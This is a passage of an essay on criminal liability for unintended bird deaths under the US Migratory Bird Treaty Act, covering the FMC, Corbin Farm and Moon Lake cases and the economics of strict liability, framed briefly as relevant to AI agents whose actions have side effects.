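# Criminal liability for unintended bird deaths, and what it implies for AI agents with side effects

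## What the Act forbids and what strict liability means

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 is a United States federal statute that makes it a crime to hunt, kill, capture, sell or possess a protected bird without the government's permission. It covers 1,106 species, which is most of the birds found in the country. For the basic offence, the text does not say that a person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or even carelessly. This omission causes far more trouble when birds die as a by-product of ordinary business than when the accused is a poacher. Suppose a duck lands on an uncovered tank of oil and dies there. The owner only wanted to store oil and may never have known that the duck came. American courts have disagreed about whether this is a crime, and the Interior Department, which administers the Act, has changed its position several times since 2017. Developers of AI agents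 (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) face a similar question when they instruct an agent to obey the law, because an agent that takes thousands of small actions will do some harm that nobody intended.

### The convention and the statute

The Act carries out a convention on migratory birds that the United States and Great Britain, acting for Canada, signed in August 1916. The Congressional Research Service's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)* (2025), a legal survey written for Congress, reprints the convention in full. According to its preamble, many species were valuable as food or ate insects that damaged forests and crops, and they were in danger of extermination because nobody protected them while they nested or travelled. To save them from "indiscriminate slaughter", the two governments used the methods of game law. They banned hunting ducks, geese and most other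 game birds from March 10 to September 1, banned hunting insect-eating birds and other nongame species all year (with exceptions for indigenous hunters), forbade the taking of nests and eggs, and restricted shipment. No article of the 1916 convention mentions industry or pollution. The treaty with Canada did not address damage from pollution until a 1995 protocol, in which both countries agreed to look for ways to prevent it.

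The convention bound only the two governments, so Congress passed the Act in 1918 to make its rules binding on private people in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld both the convention and the Act two years later in *Missouri v. Holland*. Congress has since extended the Act to birds covered by treaties with Mexico, Japan and the Soviet Union.

The central prohibition, section 703 of Title 16 of the U.S. Code, forbids people to hunt, pursue, kill, capture or take a migratory bird, or to attempt any of the last three, "at any time, by any means or in any manner". It also forbids possessing and trading the birds, including bartering, exporting and receiving them for shipment, and it covers nests, eggs and anything made from a bird's parts. The 1918 version lacked "pursue", applied the words "by any means whatever" to the carrying of birds, and put "at any time or in any manner" after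 the list of verbs. Congress moved the sweeping language to the front in 1936, when it added the Mexican treaty. Anyone arguing that the Act covers bird deaths in oil tanks will rely on that language, but "by any means" only rules out excuses about method and doesn't settle what counts as taking or killing a bird.

Congress did not define those verbs. A regulation from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the Interior Department bureau that runs the bird programme, defines "take" with a list of verbs. A person takes a bird by shooting, trapping, capturing, collecting, wounding or killing it, by hunting or pursuing it, or by trying to do any of these things. The Endangered Species Act uses the same list but adds "harass" and "harm". The Interior Department had long read "harm" to include serious habitat damage that ends up killing or injuring wildlife, and the Supreme Court upheld that reading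 in 1995. The bird regulation has no comparable word that could be read to cover habitat damage.

The contrast with the Endangered Species Act is less sharp than it used to be. In July 2026 the Trump administration narrowed the meaning of "harm" under that act, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). In September it issued a new interpretation under which a logging company or a dam builder would not break the law by killing endangered animals unintentionally, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026). However "harm" is defined, the bird statute lists "kill" as well as "take", and in ordinary English a person can kill something without meaning to.

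The penalties are in section 707, as the Act is numbered in the U.S. Code. Any "person, association, partnership, or corporation" that violates the Act or its regulations is guilty of a misdemeanour, with a maximum penalty of a $15,000 fine and six months in jail. Until 1998 the maximum fine was $500. Knowingly selling or bartering a protected bird, or knowingly taking one in order to sell it, is a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. The felony clause sets a maximum fine of $2,000, less than the misdemeanour fine, but a general statute on federal fines raises it to $250,000.

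### The prohibited act and the guilty mind

Most crimes consist of a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning the intent, knowledge or other mental fault with which the person acted. Under strict liability, the government must prove the act but does not have to prove intent, knowledge or even carelessness.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, illustrated strict liability in 2015 with an example that the Congressional Research Service recounts. A hunter without a permit shoots a bird that he mistakenly believes is not a migratory bird. He has no guilty mind, because he does not know the fact that makes his shot a crime, but under strict liability he is still guilty. He did, however, shoot the bird deliberately, and was mistaken only about what kind of bird it was.

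The owner of the oil tank made no mistake about species and did nothing to any bird. To convict, a court has to decide that leaving a tank open, followed by the death of a duck, amounts to "taking" or "killing" the duck. Strict liability does not settle that question. It makes the owner's state of mind irrelevant once the government has proved the prohibited act, but it does not define that act. A statute that requires no intent therefore does not necessarily cover every unintended death, though people who argue about the Act often assume it must. The questions of act and intent are not fully separate, because some of the verbs imply a purpose. Nobody hunts or pursues by accident, but "kill" implies no purpose, and "take" could be read either way.

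### How the misdemeanour came to need no intent

*United States v. Schultze* (1939), from a federal trial court in Kentucky, is an early and unusually plain ruling on strict liability. On September 1, 1938, four men shot mourning doves in a Jefferson County cornfield. Someone had scattered wheat and kaffir corn over a strip at the edge of the field, about 12 feet by 100, and the regulations forbade shooting doves lured by grain. The government had no evidence that the four had put the grain there or knew about it, but the judge convicted them anyway. He reasoned that Congress had left out "willfully" and "knowingly", and that the purpose of the treaty would be "largely nullified" if prosecutors had to prove what each hunter knew. He did not think this harsh, because a judge could impose a nominal fine for an innocent violation.

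The Supreme Court gave a more general justification for strict liability in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which did not involve birds. The Court observed that regulatory crimes often consist of neglect, and that the injury is the same whatever the offender intended. It added that the accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society may reasonably expect, that penalties are commonly small, and that a conviction does no grave damage to a reputation. These reasons also serve as conditions for strict liability, and in the 1980s the Act's felony clause did not meet them.

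Robert Wulff sold a necklace made of red-tailed hawk and great-horned owl talons to an undercover agent of the Fish and Wildlife Service. The indictment accused him of acting "knowingly". His lawyers asked the trial court to strike the word because the felony clause did not then contain it, and the government agreed. They then argued that a felony without guilty knowledge violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and nearby states, accepted the argument. The judges held that Congress may dispense with a guilty mind where the penalty is relatively small and conviction "does not gravely besmirch". They found that two years in prison was not a small penalty, and that a convicted felon in Michigan also lost the right to sit on a jury and to own a gun. The court struck down the felony clause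 but said its opinion did not affect the earlier rulings on the misdemeanour.

Congress fixed the felony provision in November 1986 by adding the word "knowingly". About two weeks later another appeals court, the Third Circuit, found the old version constitutional, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Engler* (1986). By then the courts' disagreement affected only cases under the old text.

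Most appeals courts that had considered baiting followed the Kentucky judge's approach, but the Fifth Circuit required proof that hunters should at least have known of the bait. A dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out this conflict in the Catlett case. In 1998 Congress adopted the Fifth Circuit's rule in substance, so the four dove hunters would now be guilty only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the grain.

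Both times, Congress left the ordinary misdemeanour unchanged, and Senate committees wrote that this was intentional. The 1998 committee also stated that offences under the Act had been strict liability crimes since 1918. That statement, made eighty years later, is not strong evidence of what the 1918 Congress meant. The amendments are better evidence, because legislators who knew how the courts read the misdemeanour twice added a mental element to neighbouring provisions without adding one to the misdemeanour itself.

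The appeals courts broadly agree that the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence. In *United States v. Apollo Energies, Inc* (2010), a case about Kansas oil operators, the Tenth Circuit listed at least seven other regional appeals courts that had treated it that way by 1997, some in direct holdings and some in passing. The Fifth Circuit joined them in 2002. Even the Eighth Circuit, the most doubtful of the group, conceded that strict liability "may be appropriate when dealing with hunters and poachers".

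This agreement may be of limited use in deciding the duck's case, because many of the cases behind it involved people who were dealing with birds on purpose. One defendant possessed eagle and owl feathers, another shot more birds than the daily limit, and others hunted over bait. They had clearly committed the prohibited act, and only their state of mind was at issue. In the tank owner's case, the dispute is over whether there was a prohibited act at all. Appeals courts disagree, with some convicting companies for unintended deaths and others limiting the Act to conduct aimed at birds.

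### Incidental take

The Interior Department calls the disputed category incidental take, which it defines as take that an activity causes but that "is not the purpose of that activity". Oil pits, power lines, wind turbines and communication towers all cause it. A death can be incidental even if it was foreseen. A wind farm operator may be nearly certain that some birds will hit the blades this year, but those deaths are still incidental because killing birds is not the purpose of running the wind farm.

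Congress itself used the term in 2002. After a court ruled against the Navy over training exercises near Guam, Congress exempted the armed forces from section 703 for the "incidental taking" of birds during military readiness activities and told the Interior Department to write a permanent exemption. The exemption did not cover the armed forces' industrial work, because Congress excluded "the operation of industrial activities" from its definition of military readiness. The armed forces would not have needed an exemption if the Act reached only hunters and traders, which is some evidence for the broad reading. But Congress may have wanted only to let the exercises continue, without forming a view about anybody else.

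Private businesses have no comparable permission. The Fish and Wildlife Service issues permits for activities such as scientific collecting, taxidermy, falconry and the control of birds that damage crops. It can also grant a "special purpose" permit to an applicant who shows a benefit to birds or some other compelling justification. It has no general permit for incidental take under this Act, although it runs such a scheme for eagles under a separate statute. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2025) records that the Biden administration began work on one in 2021 and that the Service withdrew the proposal in April 2025. So if the broad reading is right, the tank owner has no routine way to make the duck's death lawful in advance. The owner can cover the tank, but otherwise has to rely on officials not to prosecute.

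### Who enforces the Act

The Fish and Wildlife Service investigates and recommends prosecutions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* sets out its officers' power to arrest without a warrant anyone who breaks the Act in front of them. Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. The Solicitor, the Interior Department's chief lawyer, issues formal opinions on what a statute means (M-Opinions), which bind the department but not the courts. The April 2025 opinion limits the Act to acts whose purpose is to take or kill birds. Prosecutions are few. TRAC's *Taking, killing, or possessing migratory birds unlawful*, a tally of federal cases, showed 17 prosecutions and 8 convictions under section 703 for fiscal year 2026, and that section covers poachers and feather dealers as well as companies.

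Private citizens cannot enforce the Act against a company. A birdwatcher who finds the duck can report it but cannot sue, whereas the Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue. Conservation groups have partly worked around this by suing federal agencies under the general law on unlawful agency action. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., applies section 703 to agencies, but the Eighth and Eleventh Circuits do not.

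The last institution is the regional appeals courts, or circuits. Each circuit's interpretation of federal law binds the trial courts in its group of states unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers incidental take, so the tank owner's legal position depends partly on which state the tank is in.

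## FMC's pesticide pond: guilt without knowledge

In February 1978, in *United States v. FMC Corporation*, the Second Circuit upheld a chemical company's conviction for killing birds that the company had spent weeks trying to keep away from its pond. The decision would matter to the tank's owner if the tank were in New York, Connecticut or Vermont, the states this federal appeals court covers. The Second Circuit was the first appeals court to apply the Act to deaths that were a by-product of industrial work. The judges wrote that neither the legislative history nor earlier decisions helped them, so they would have to rely on common sense.

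### How the poison reached the pond

FMC made pesticides at Middleport, New York. Some of its products, the dithiocarbamates, generated large amounts of wastewater, which the company kept in a ten-acre pond that held about 12 million gallons. The plant also made carbofuran, an insecticide that farmers used mainly on corn. Carbofuran is dangerous to people, so workers washed down the areas where they made it. The wash water went into a sump, where chemical treatment was supposed to break down all the carbofuran into harmless substances before the water went into the pond.

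In the months before the spring of 1975, FMC started washing more often to protect its workers. The carbofuran no longer stayed in the sump long enough to break down, and the plant pumped it straight into the pond. Tests later showed a concentration of about 75 parts per million, roughly 200 times the level that poses a significant risk of death to birds. A state wildlife pathologist testified that one ordinary drink would probably kill most birds.

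The open water attracted migrating waterfowl. The first five dead birds were found around April 11, and on April 23 the people removing dead birds found 26 Canada geese and eight or nine ducks. State officials visited two days later, and a state chemist came on May 7, but nobody yet knew the cause. FMC put styrofoam floats on the water to frighten birds off, though some evidence suggested that the floats attracted more birds, as hunting decoys do. A federal wildlife agent suggested other methods in mid-May. FMC tried loud cannons, which disturbed the neighbours at night. On May 29 it learned that carbofuran was the suspected cause. It posted guards in June, but some fell asleep, and birds kept dying. The company did not test the sump until the end of June, when it found that the sump wasn't working. Nets, alarms, better guarding and chemical treatment of the pond were more effective in July,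 and by the time of the trial FMC had filled in the pond and built a treatment plant.

The appeals court assumed, perhaps generously, that FMC did not know for some weeks what was killing the birds. Before the trial, Chief Judge John Curtin described earlier trouble at the plant in *United States v. FMC Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, 1977). Waste from the same pond had killed fish downstream in October 1974. On April 8, 1975, three days before the first dead birds, FMC signed an agreement with the state that was meant to keep Furadan, the trade name for carbofuran, out of a nearby creek. This does not prove that anyone at FMC connected the dead geese with the sump, but the company had some reason to suspect that carbofuran was getting into the pond. The appeals court did not mention the fish or the agreement, and under strict liability it did not need to.

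### The trial

Curtin had doubts about the prosecution at first. The only similar case he could find, about oil sludge pits in Colorado, had ended without a trial. He asked whether the government could also charge land developers and the builders of tall buildings, and whether a company with 1,000 dead birds would owe $500 for each. He ordered the prosecutors to explain what conduct the Act prohibited and what they would have to prove. He also granted FMC a jury. A defendant has no right to a jury for a single petty offence, but Curtin thought that 36 counts added up to a serious offence.

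Curtin told the jurors that good intentions and measures to protect the birds were "not a defense", and that they must convict if products from the plant had killed the birds. Nobody disputed that the pond water had killed the birds, so the Second Circuit called the instruction "virtually a directed verdict". The jurors still convicted FMC on only 18 of the 36 counts. The appeals judges could find no pattern in the verdicts and joked about the jurors' preferences among species.

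Sources differ on how many birds the conviction covered. The appeals opinion describes a conviction for killing 92 birds, which is the total in the indictment. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's press release *Pesticide Plant Fined for Migratory Bird Violations* (1977) says that the 18 counts on which FMC was convicted covered 23 birds, and that agents found 92 dead birds "as well as numerous other carcasses". Since the jury acquitted FMC on half the counts, 23 is probably the better figure for the conviction. The Service estimated that thousands of birds had died during the spring migration.

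Curtin fined FMC $100 a count and then cancelled the fine on all but five counts, leaving $500 to pay. According to the press release, he did so because the company had spent more than $4 million on the problem. He also called the prosecution a public service. FMC was the first major corporation convicted by a jury under the Act.

### Whether FMC had done anything to the birds

On appeal, FMC argued that the word "kill" implied deliberate action, and that unlike the hunters in the baiting cases, it had taken none against any bird. The owner of the oil tank would make the same argument.

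The judges answered that a failure to act can count as an act when a person has a duty to act. They relied on *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rodents had gotten into food in a company warehouse. They added that FMC had also taken an affirmative act by making a pesticide it knew to be highly toxic, and had then failed to keep it out of the pond.

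This is the weakest part of the opinion. Making carbofuran was lawful and did not by itself kill any birds. Failing to contain it was a crime only if the law required FMC to contain it for the birds' sake, and the judges did not say where that duty came from. In *Park*, the duty came from a statute regulating food sellers. Here, the only possible source was the Act's ban on killing, and the parties disagreed about what that ban covered. The judges saw part of this problem and asked in a footnote whether "kill" should be read together with the verbs around it, as the usual result of hunting or capturing, but they left the question open. In *CITGO*, the Fifth Circuit later accused them of confusing the prohibited act with the guilty mind.

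The judges turned to tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm, to fill the gap. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, John Rylands created a reservoir on his land. The water burst through a disused mine shaft and flooded the coal mine of his neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Rylands was not at fault, but the courts made him pay. They held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it at his peril". In the House of Lords, Lord Cranworth said that such a person is liable "however careful he may have been", according to E-Law Resources' case summary, *Rylands v Fletcher*. Curtin's instruction to the FMC jury was much the same. However, the Lords confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, and English law now also requires that the harm was foreseeable.

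The Second Circuit drew from these cases the principle that an enterprise with unusual hazards "must pay its way", quoting a 1956 torts textbook. It conceded that the carbofuran had never left FMC's property and that the birds had come to it, but did not think this mattered. A larger difference is that Rylands paid for a flooded mine but was not convicted of a crime. Strict liability in tort decides which of two parties should bear a loss, and a court can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong without condemning him. A criminal conviction condemns the defendant, and FMC's $500 fine did not compensate anyone for a loss.

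### Windows and cars

If a company is guilty whenever its operations kill a bird, a homeowner whose picture window kills one seems to be guilty too. The judges wrote that reading the Act to cover deaths from cars, airplanes and windows "would offend reason and common sense", but also that such cases could be left to "the sound discretion of prosecutors and the courts". These views are hard to reconcile, because prosecutors have discretion only over deaths the Act covers. If it covers deaths from windows, the homeowner has committed a crime and depends on the restraint of officials.

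That May, the Environmental Law Reporter's comment *Courts Hold Scienter Not Required for Conviction Under Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (1978) took the second view. "Scienter" means guilty knowledge. The comment described the result as strict criminal liability that only the discretion of prosecutors or sentencing judges could soften, and it called the reasoning "less than crystalline".

Tort law offered a more principled way to exclude windows and cars, but the judges did not use it. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that American courts generally impose strict liability only on an activity that is highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is also uncommon. Blasting meets both tests. Driving is too common, and windows presumably are too. Pesticides are harder to place,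 because some courts have called spraying common and others uncommon.

Shavell thinks the second test is a mistake, because an activity does not become safer when more people take it up. He could find no other country that uses it. Without it, a court could still excuse the homeowner because one window is not very dangerous to birds. That reasoning works for each window separately, but it leaves nobody responsible for the birds that a million windows kill together. The same problem arises with any diffuse harm, meaning harm made up of many small or improbable effects.

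The last paragraph of the FMC opinion is more cautious than the reasoning before it. The judges said that not every bird death would lead to criminal liability. They upheld this conviction because the Act mentions no mental state, the fines were small, Congress considered the birds important, and FMC had made a highly toxic chemical and let it escape. On a narrow reading, the decision covers only manufacturers of dangerous poisons and does not settle the case of the duck in the oil tank.

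### One spraying and a thousand ducks

A month before the FMC decision, a federal trial court in California ruled on bird deaths from the same chemical in *United States v. Corbin Farm Service* (1978). On March 21 a licensed aerial operator, Frank Michaud, had sprayed Furadan on an alfalfa field less than three miles from a national wildlife refuge. The label warned against using it on fields where waterfowl were "known to repeatedly feed". Prosecutors had a witness who had seen many birds feeding there the day before. They also had evidence that the pesticide dealer's adviser had told the farmer to irrigate the field first, so that run-off would not kill fish, but had not warned the operator about waterfowl.

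The spraying allegedly killed more than 1,000 American wigeons, a species of duck, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *United States of America v. Corbin Farm Service* (1978). Prosecutors chose ten of the ducks and charged the farmer, the adviser and the operator with ten counts each. The prosecutors admitted they had no direct evidence that anyone meant to kill birds.

Judge MacBride ruled before trial that the Act covers poisoning and that the government did not have to prove intent. The defendants had pointed to the eagle protection statute, which Congress modelled on the Act but which requires knowledge or "wanton disregard" for a criminal conviction. MacBride replied that the eagle statute's penalties were far more severe, so its stricter mental requirement did not imply that the Act had one too.

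Michaud objected that on the government's theory a driver would be guilty whenever a wigeon flew into his car. Rather than leave such cases to prosecutors' discretion, MacBride distinguished the driver, who "is not reasonably in a position to prevent the bird's death", from someone applying pesticide, who might foresee the danger and prevent it. He said that if the defendants had taken reasonable care, that would present "a very different question", which he left for the trial. Both judges agreed that the government need not prove intent, but MacBride left open a defence that Curtin had ruled out when he told the FMC jury that care made no difference.

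MacBride also had to decide how many crimes the defendants had allegedly committed. The Act forbids killing "any migratory bird", so one death is enough for an offence, but it is unclear from that wording whether ten deaths make ten offences. The government's practice varied. An oil company in Utah had pleaded guilty to 14 counts for 14 ducks in its pits and paid the maximum fine of $7,000. In the FMC case, prosecutors grouped the birds by species and date, so about 26 geese found on one day were one count and a single goose found two weeks later was another.

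Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In 1955 the Supreme Court had applied the rule to a man who took two women across a state line on one trip, and held that he had committed only one offence. MacBride also relied on the history of the Act. When Congress created the felony for commercial hunters in 1960, a Senate committee complained that they faced the same penalty as a sportsman who shot one bird over the limit. That complaint would have made little sense if each bird already counted as a separate crime. MacBride concluded that one spraying was one offence and dismissed nine of the ten counts. The Ninth Circuit adopted his reasoning in July 1978.

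The ruling cut each defendant's maximum fine for the ducks from $5,000 to $500. If prosecutors had charged a count for every duck, the maximum would have fallen from more than half a million dollars to the same $500. Under the ruling, each spraying that kills ducks is one offence, whether it kills one duck or a thousand. The rule is easiest to apply when the harm comes from one decision on one day. At FMC's plant the pumps ran for weeks, and it is unclear how many "acts" that was. FMC argued that it was one course of conduct and so one offence. Curtin rejected the argument, apparently without a written opinion.

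### Would strict liability reduce the harm?

The principle that an enterprise "must pay its way" has an economic justification as well as one based on fairness. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared strict liability with a negligence rule, under which a person who causes harm pays for it only if he took less than reasonable care. Shavell distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. For a pesticide plant, care means nets and a working sump, and the level of activity is how much pesticide it makes.

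A later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a simple version of the model. Let z be the number of units of activity and b(z) the benefit from them. Each unit requires spending x on care, and even with that care it causes some expected harm, p(x)h, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The net benefit to society is

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

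A numerical example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the marginal benefit of activity is 10 − z, so each unit is worth less than the one before. The total benefit is 10z − z²/2. Suppose also that proper care costs 3 a unit and the remaining harm is 2 a unit.

Under the negligence rule, a company that takes proper care doesn't pay for the remaining harm. Its only cost is the 3 it spends on care, so it expands until 10 − z = 3, or z = 7. Under strict liability it also pays 2 for the remaining harm, so it stops expanding when 10 − z = 5, or z = 5.

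| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit that the company bears | 3 | 5 |
| Level of activity, z | 7 | 5 |
| Total benefit | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| Total cost of care | 21 | 15 |
| Remaining harm | 14 | 10 |
| Net social benefit | 10.5 | 12.5 |

The company is equally careful under both rules. Strict liability gives a better result because it discourages the last two units of activity, which produce a benefit of 8 but cost society 10 in care and harm. A court could in theory achieve the same result by treating excessive activity as negligent, but it would have to decide how much pesticide a company ought to make. Shavell doubted that courts could do this well.

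Strict liability can also make companies more careful. As Shavell pointed out in 2018, a negligence rule encourages only the precautions that a court can judge. A jury can easily understand that a guard should stay awake, but it would have more trouble deciding how long wash water should stand in a sump or how often a company should test the water. A company that pays for every death has a reason to test the water even if nobody could later prove that it should have.

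The simplest version of the model assumes that victims will not change their behaviour in response to the law. Birds fit this assumption better than people do, because no liability rule will affect where a duck lands. Pedestrians might change their behaviour, and then neither rule gives an ideal result.

FMC's extra washing was meant to protect its workers, but it also poisoned the birds. If a company had to pay for dead birds but not for sick workers, it might wash less. Strict liability gives the right incentives here only if the company has to pay for both kinds of harm.

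### The trouble with a $500 fine

The most serious problem with applying this model to the Act is that the model assumes the company pays an amount equal to the harm. The incentives are the same whether the money goes to a victim or to the government, but they depend heavily on the amount. FMC paid $500. If thousands of birds died, that is well under a dollar a bird, and it is hard to believe a Canada goose was worth so little to the public.

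Shavell showed that when companies pay for less than the harm they cause, they take too little care and do too much of the activity. To extend the numerical example, suppose the harm would be 8 a unit without care, instead of 2. A company that pays in full will spend 3 on care to avoid 6 in harm. A company that expects to pay 5 percent of the harm would save only 0.3 by spending that 3, so it takes no care. Its activity rises to 9.6, and society's net benefit falls from 12.5 to about −27. This result under strict liability is far worse than the result under a negligence rule that works.

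The shortfall is larger because many deaths go undetected. If a company that causes harm has a one in twenty chance of having to pay, the payment must be twenty times the harm to give the right incentive. Small carcasses are easy to miss, so by this logic fines for killing birds should be well above the value of the birds. But under the counting rule in the Corbin Farm case, once one bird has died from a spraying, further deaths do not raise the maximum fine, so the fine gives the person spraying no reason to spare the rest. MacBride may well have been right about what Congress meant in 1918 and 1960, but if he was, the Act's penalties do not track the harm closely enough for the economic argument to support them.

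Beyond the fine, a conviction may damage a company's reputation, and individual managers can face jail. Courts don't adjust the stigma of a conviction to the number of birds killed, so these consequences could make up for a small fine or go well beyond the harm. If they go well beyond it, the company would spend too much on precautions or give up work that was worth doing.

FMC's behaviour suggests that the fine had little effect on its decisions. The company had already spent more than $4 million when Curtin set the fine at $500. The investigation, the prospect of a conviction and pressure from the state may each have prompted the spending. The state held a $10,000 bond that FMC would forfeit if it broke the agreement about the creek. Shavell (1984) argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and direct regulation depends partly on whether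 those who cause harm can pay for all of it and whether anyone is likely to sue them. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, so regulation has the advantage on the second point. New York was already regulating FMC's waste, but its agreement dealt with the water flowing into the creek, while the birds were landing on the pond.

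## Power poles and oil heaters: foreseeability as the limit

In the FMC case, the Second Circuit left bird deaths from windows and cars to prosecutors' discretion. Two later decisions, about power poles in Colorado and oil equipment in Kansas, replaced that discretion with a legal test. Under the test, a company is guilty only if it was the proximate cause of a bird's death, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to count it. In practice this depends mostly on whether the company could have foreseen the death, and it does not matter whether the company wanted it.

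### Moon Lake's power poles

Moon Lake Electric Association, a rural cooperative, supplied electricity in northeastern Utah and northwestern Colorado. Its lines to an oil field near Rangely, Colorado, ran across 3,096 poles. The field had few trees, so eagles, hawks and owls used the poles to rest and look for prey. If a large bird's wingtips touch two exposed electrical contacts as it lands or takes off, the current can kill it instantly.

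Prosecutors alleged that Moon Lake had left 2,450 of the poles without inexpensive protective equipment, and that this had killed or injured 38 birds of prey in 29 months. In June 1998 they charged the cooperative over 17 of the birds: 12 golden eagles, four ferruginous hawks and a great horned owl. Six counts were under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act and seven were under the eagle protection statute, which has a stricter mental requirement.

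The equipment was inexpensive for a single pole. *Power poles make deadly perches*, a High Country News article from about the time of the case, put the cost of perches, insulation and rearranged wires at upwards of $150 for an existing pole, but only $8 to $12 for a new one. Equipping 2,450 existing poles would have cost at least $367,500, a large expense for a rural cooperative.

The danger was well known. Interior Department officials had explained it to a Senate subcommittee in 1972, when power companies were already working to space wires farther apart. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Colorado Case Boosts Migratory Bird Protection*, Moon Lake had failed to respond to requests to correct repeated problems at Rangely, while many other utilities cooperated.

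### Whether the Act covers only hunters

Moon Lake asked the court to dismiss the charges before trial, arguing that Congress had meant to punish only hunters, poachers and others who harm birds on purpose. In *United States v. Moon Lake Electric Association Incorporated*, Judge Babcock (1999) refused. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, had held in 1997 that the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence, so Moon Lake's intentions were irrelevant. Babcock still had to decide whether electrocuting a bird with a power line was a prohibited act.

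He went through the verbs in the Act and in the Interior Department's definition of "take". In his view, "hunt", "capture", "shoot" and "trap" are the only ones that describe what hunters and poachers alone do. Other people can kill, wound, collect or ship a bird. If "kill" meant only killing by hunters, it would add nothing to the verbs around it, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. He also noted that the Act forbids selling a bird that died of natural causes, so Congress cannot have been concerned only with how birds die.

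This is a good answer to the claim that the Act covers only hunters, but it doesn't show that the Act covers power lines. A farmer who puts out poison for blackbirds kills them without hunting, shooting or trapping. "Kill" would therefore have its own meaning even if the Act covered only acts directed at birds, and that reading would exclude Moon Lake, which hadn't aimed anything at them.

The congressional debates of 1917 and 1918 were mostly about hunting, but Babcock found some remarks that pointed to a wider purpose. One congressman observed that nobody hunted insect-eating birds, which the Act nevertheless protects. Another worried that a barefoot boy who threw a stone and broke a robin's egg "largely through inadvertence" would be hauled into court. People who dislike a bill often exaggerate what it will do, so this remark is weak evidence. Babcock concluded only that the history could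 support either reading, and he relied on the text.

Moon Lake also pointed out that the government had never prosecuted a utility over its power lines. The judge replied that the government had brought at least five cases against companies over oil pits, wastewater and pesticides, beginning in 1973, and that it did not have to prosecute every kind of violation for the Act to remain enforceable.

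### Proximate cause instead of discretion

The cooperative's last argument about the Act's scope was that the government's reading led to absurd results, such as criminal liability for drivers and homeowners. Babcock agreed that trusting prosecutors would not solve this problem, because what counts as a crime should not depend on officials' good intentions. He thought the solution lay in causation.

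When a crime consists of bringing about a result, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was its proximate cause. Under the law dictionary definition the judge used, the injury must follow from the conduct in a natural and continuous sequence, without an independent event that breaks the connection, and must be one that "might be reasonably anticipated or foreseen". He wrote that a bird's death is generally "not a probable consequence" of driving a car, flying an airplane, maintaining an office building or living in a house with a picture window, so people who do these things would not normally be guilty even if a bird died.

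However, a consequence can be foreseeable without being probable. Any driver can foresee hitting a bird someday, though it is unlikely on any particular trip. The word "probable" comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that American lawyers drafted to guide legislatures. Hamilton (2017) explains in *A Relic of the Past or the Future of Environmental Criminal Law?* that, under the code, when a crime requires no guilty mind, the harm must be "a probable consequence of the actor's conduct". She recommends that courts apply a proximate cause test to every bird death under the Act, but she defines the test sometimes by probability and sometimes by foreseeability.

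Corcoran (1999), a Justice Department prosecutor writing in his own name, thought the judge had his facts wrong. In *Migratory Bird Treaty Act: Strict Criminal Liability for Non-Hunting, Human Caused Bird Deaths*, he argued that deaths from collisions with cars, aircraft and fixed structures are easier to foresee and avoid than electrocutions. He compared Moon Lake's 38 birds with more than 5,000 that died at radio towers on the Great Plains in January 1998. The tower lights had attracted the birds, and fog and blowing snow hid the towers and their supporting wires. Nobody prosecuted the owner. Corcoran concluded that courts were making policy on mistaken assumptions and should leave policy to legislators and regulators.

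The towers are a good reason to doubt the judge's list of innocent activities, but they don't show that the test is wrong. If an owner knows that lights on a tower attract birds in bad weather, a court could find that the owner proximately caused the next deaths. The judge wrote only that buildings and cars would not "normally" lead to liability.

No jury applied the test to Moon Lake, because the cooperative pleaded guilty in April 1999 to three counts under each statute. By pleading guilty to the eagle counts, it admitted to more than an innocent accident. In August the court sentenced it to three years' probation and $100,000 in penalties and ordered it to retrofit its lines, according to the Department of Justice's *Electric Utility Sentenced for Killing Eagles and Hawks* (1999). Moon Lake also had to carry out a bird protection plan and hire a consultant to advise its managers on electrocutions.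 The department called the case the first in which a court had said that the two statutes could apply to a utility whose equipment electrocutes birds.

The penalty was 200 times what FMC paid, but less than a third of the estimated cost of fixing the poles. A utility that expected only the fine would have saved money by leaving the poles as they were. The order to retrofit the lines was therefore probably the most useful part of the sentence.

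### From one pole to a thousand

*Raptor Electrocution Rates for a Utility in the Intermountain Western United States* (Lehman, Savidge and colleagues, 2010) reports a later search for dead raptors and ravens along Moon Lake's lines. The search covered randomly chosen poles and stretches of line from July 2001 to May 2003. The estimated rate was 0.0036 to 0.0112 deaths per pole per year, or one bird every 89 to 278 years at an average pole.

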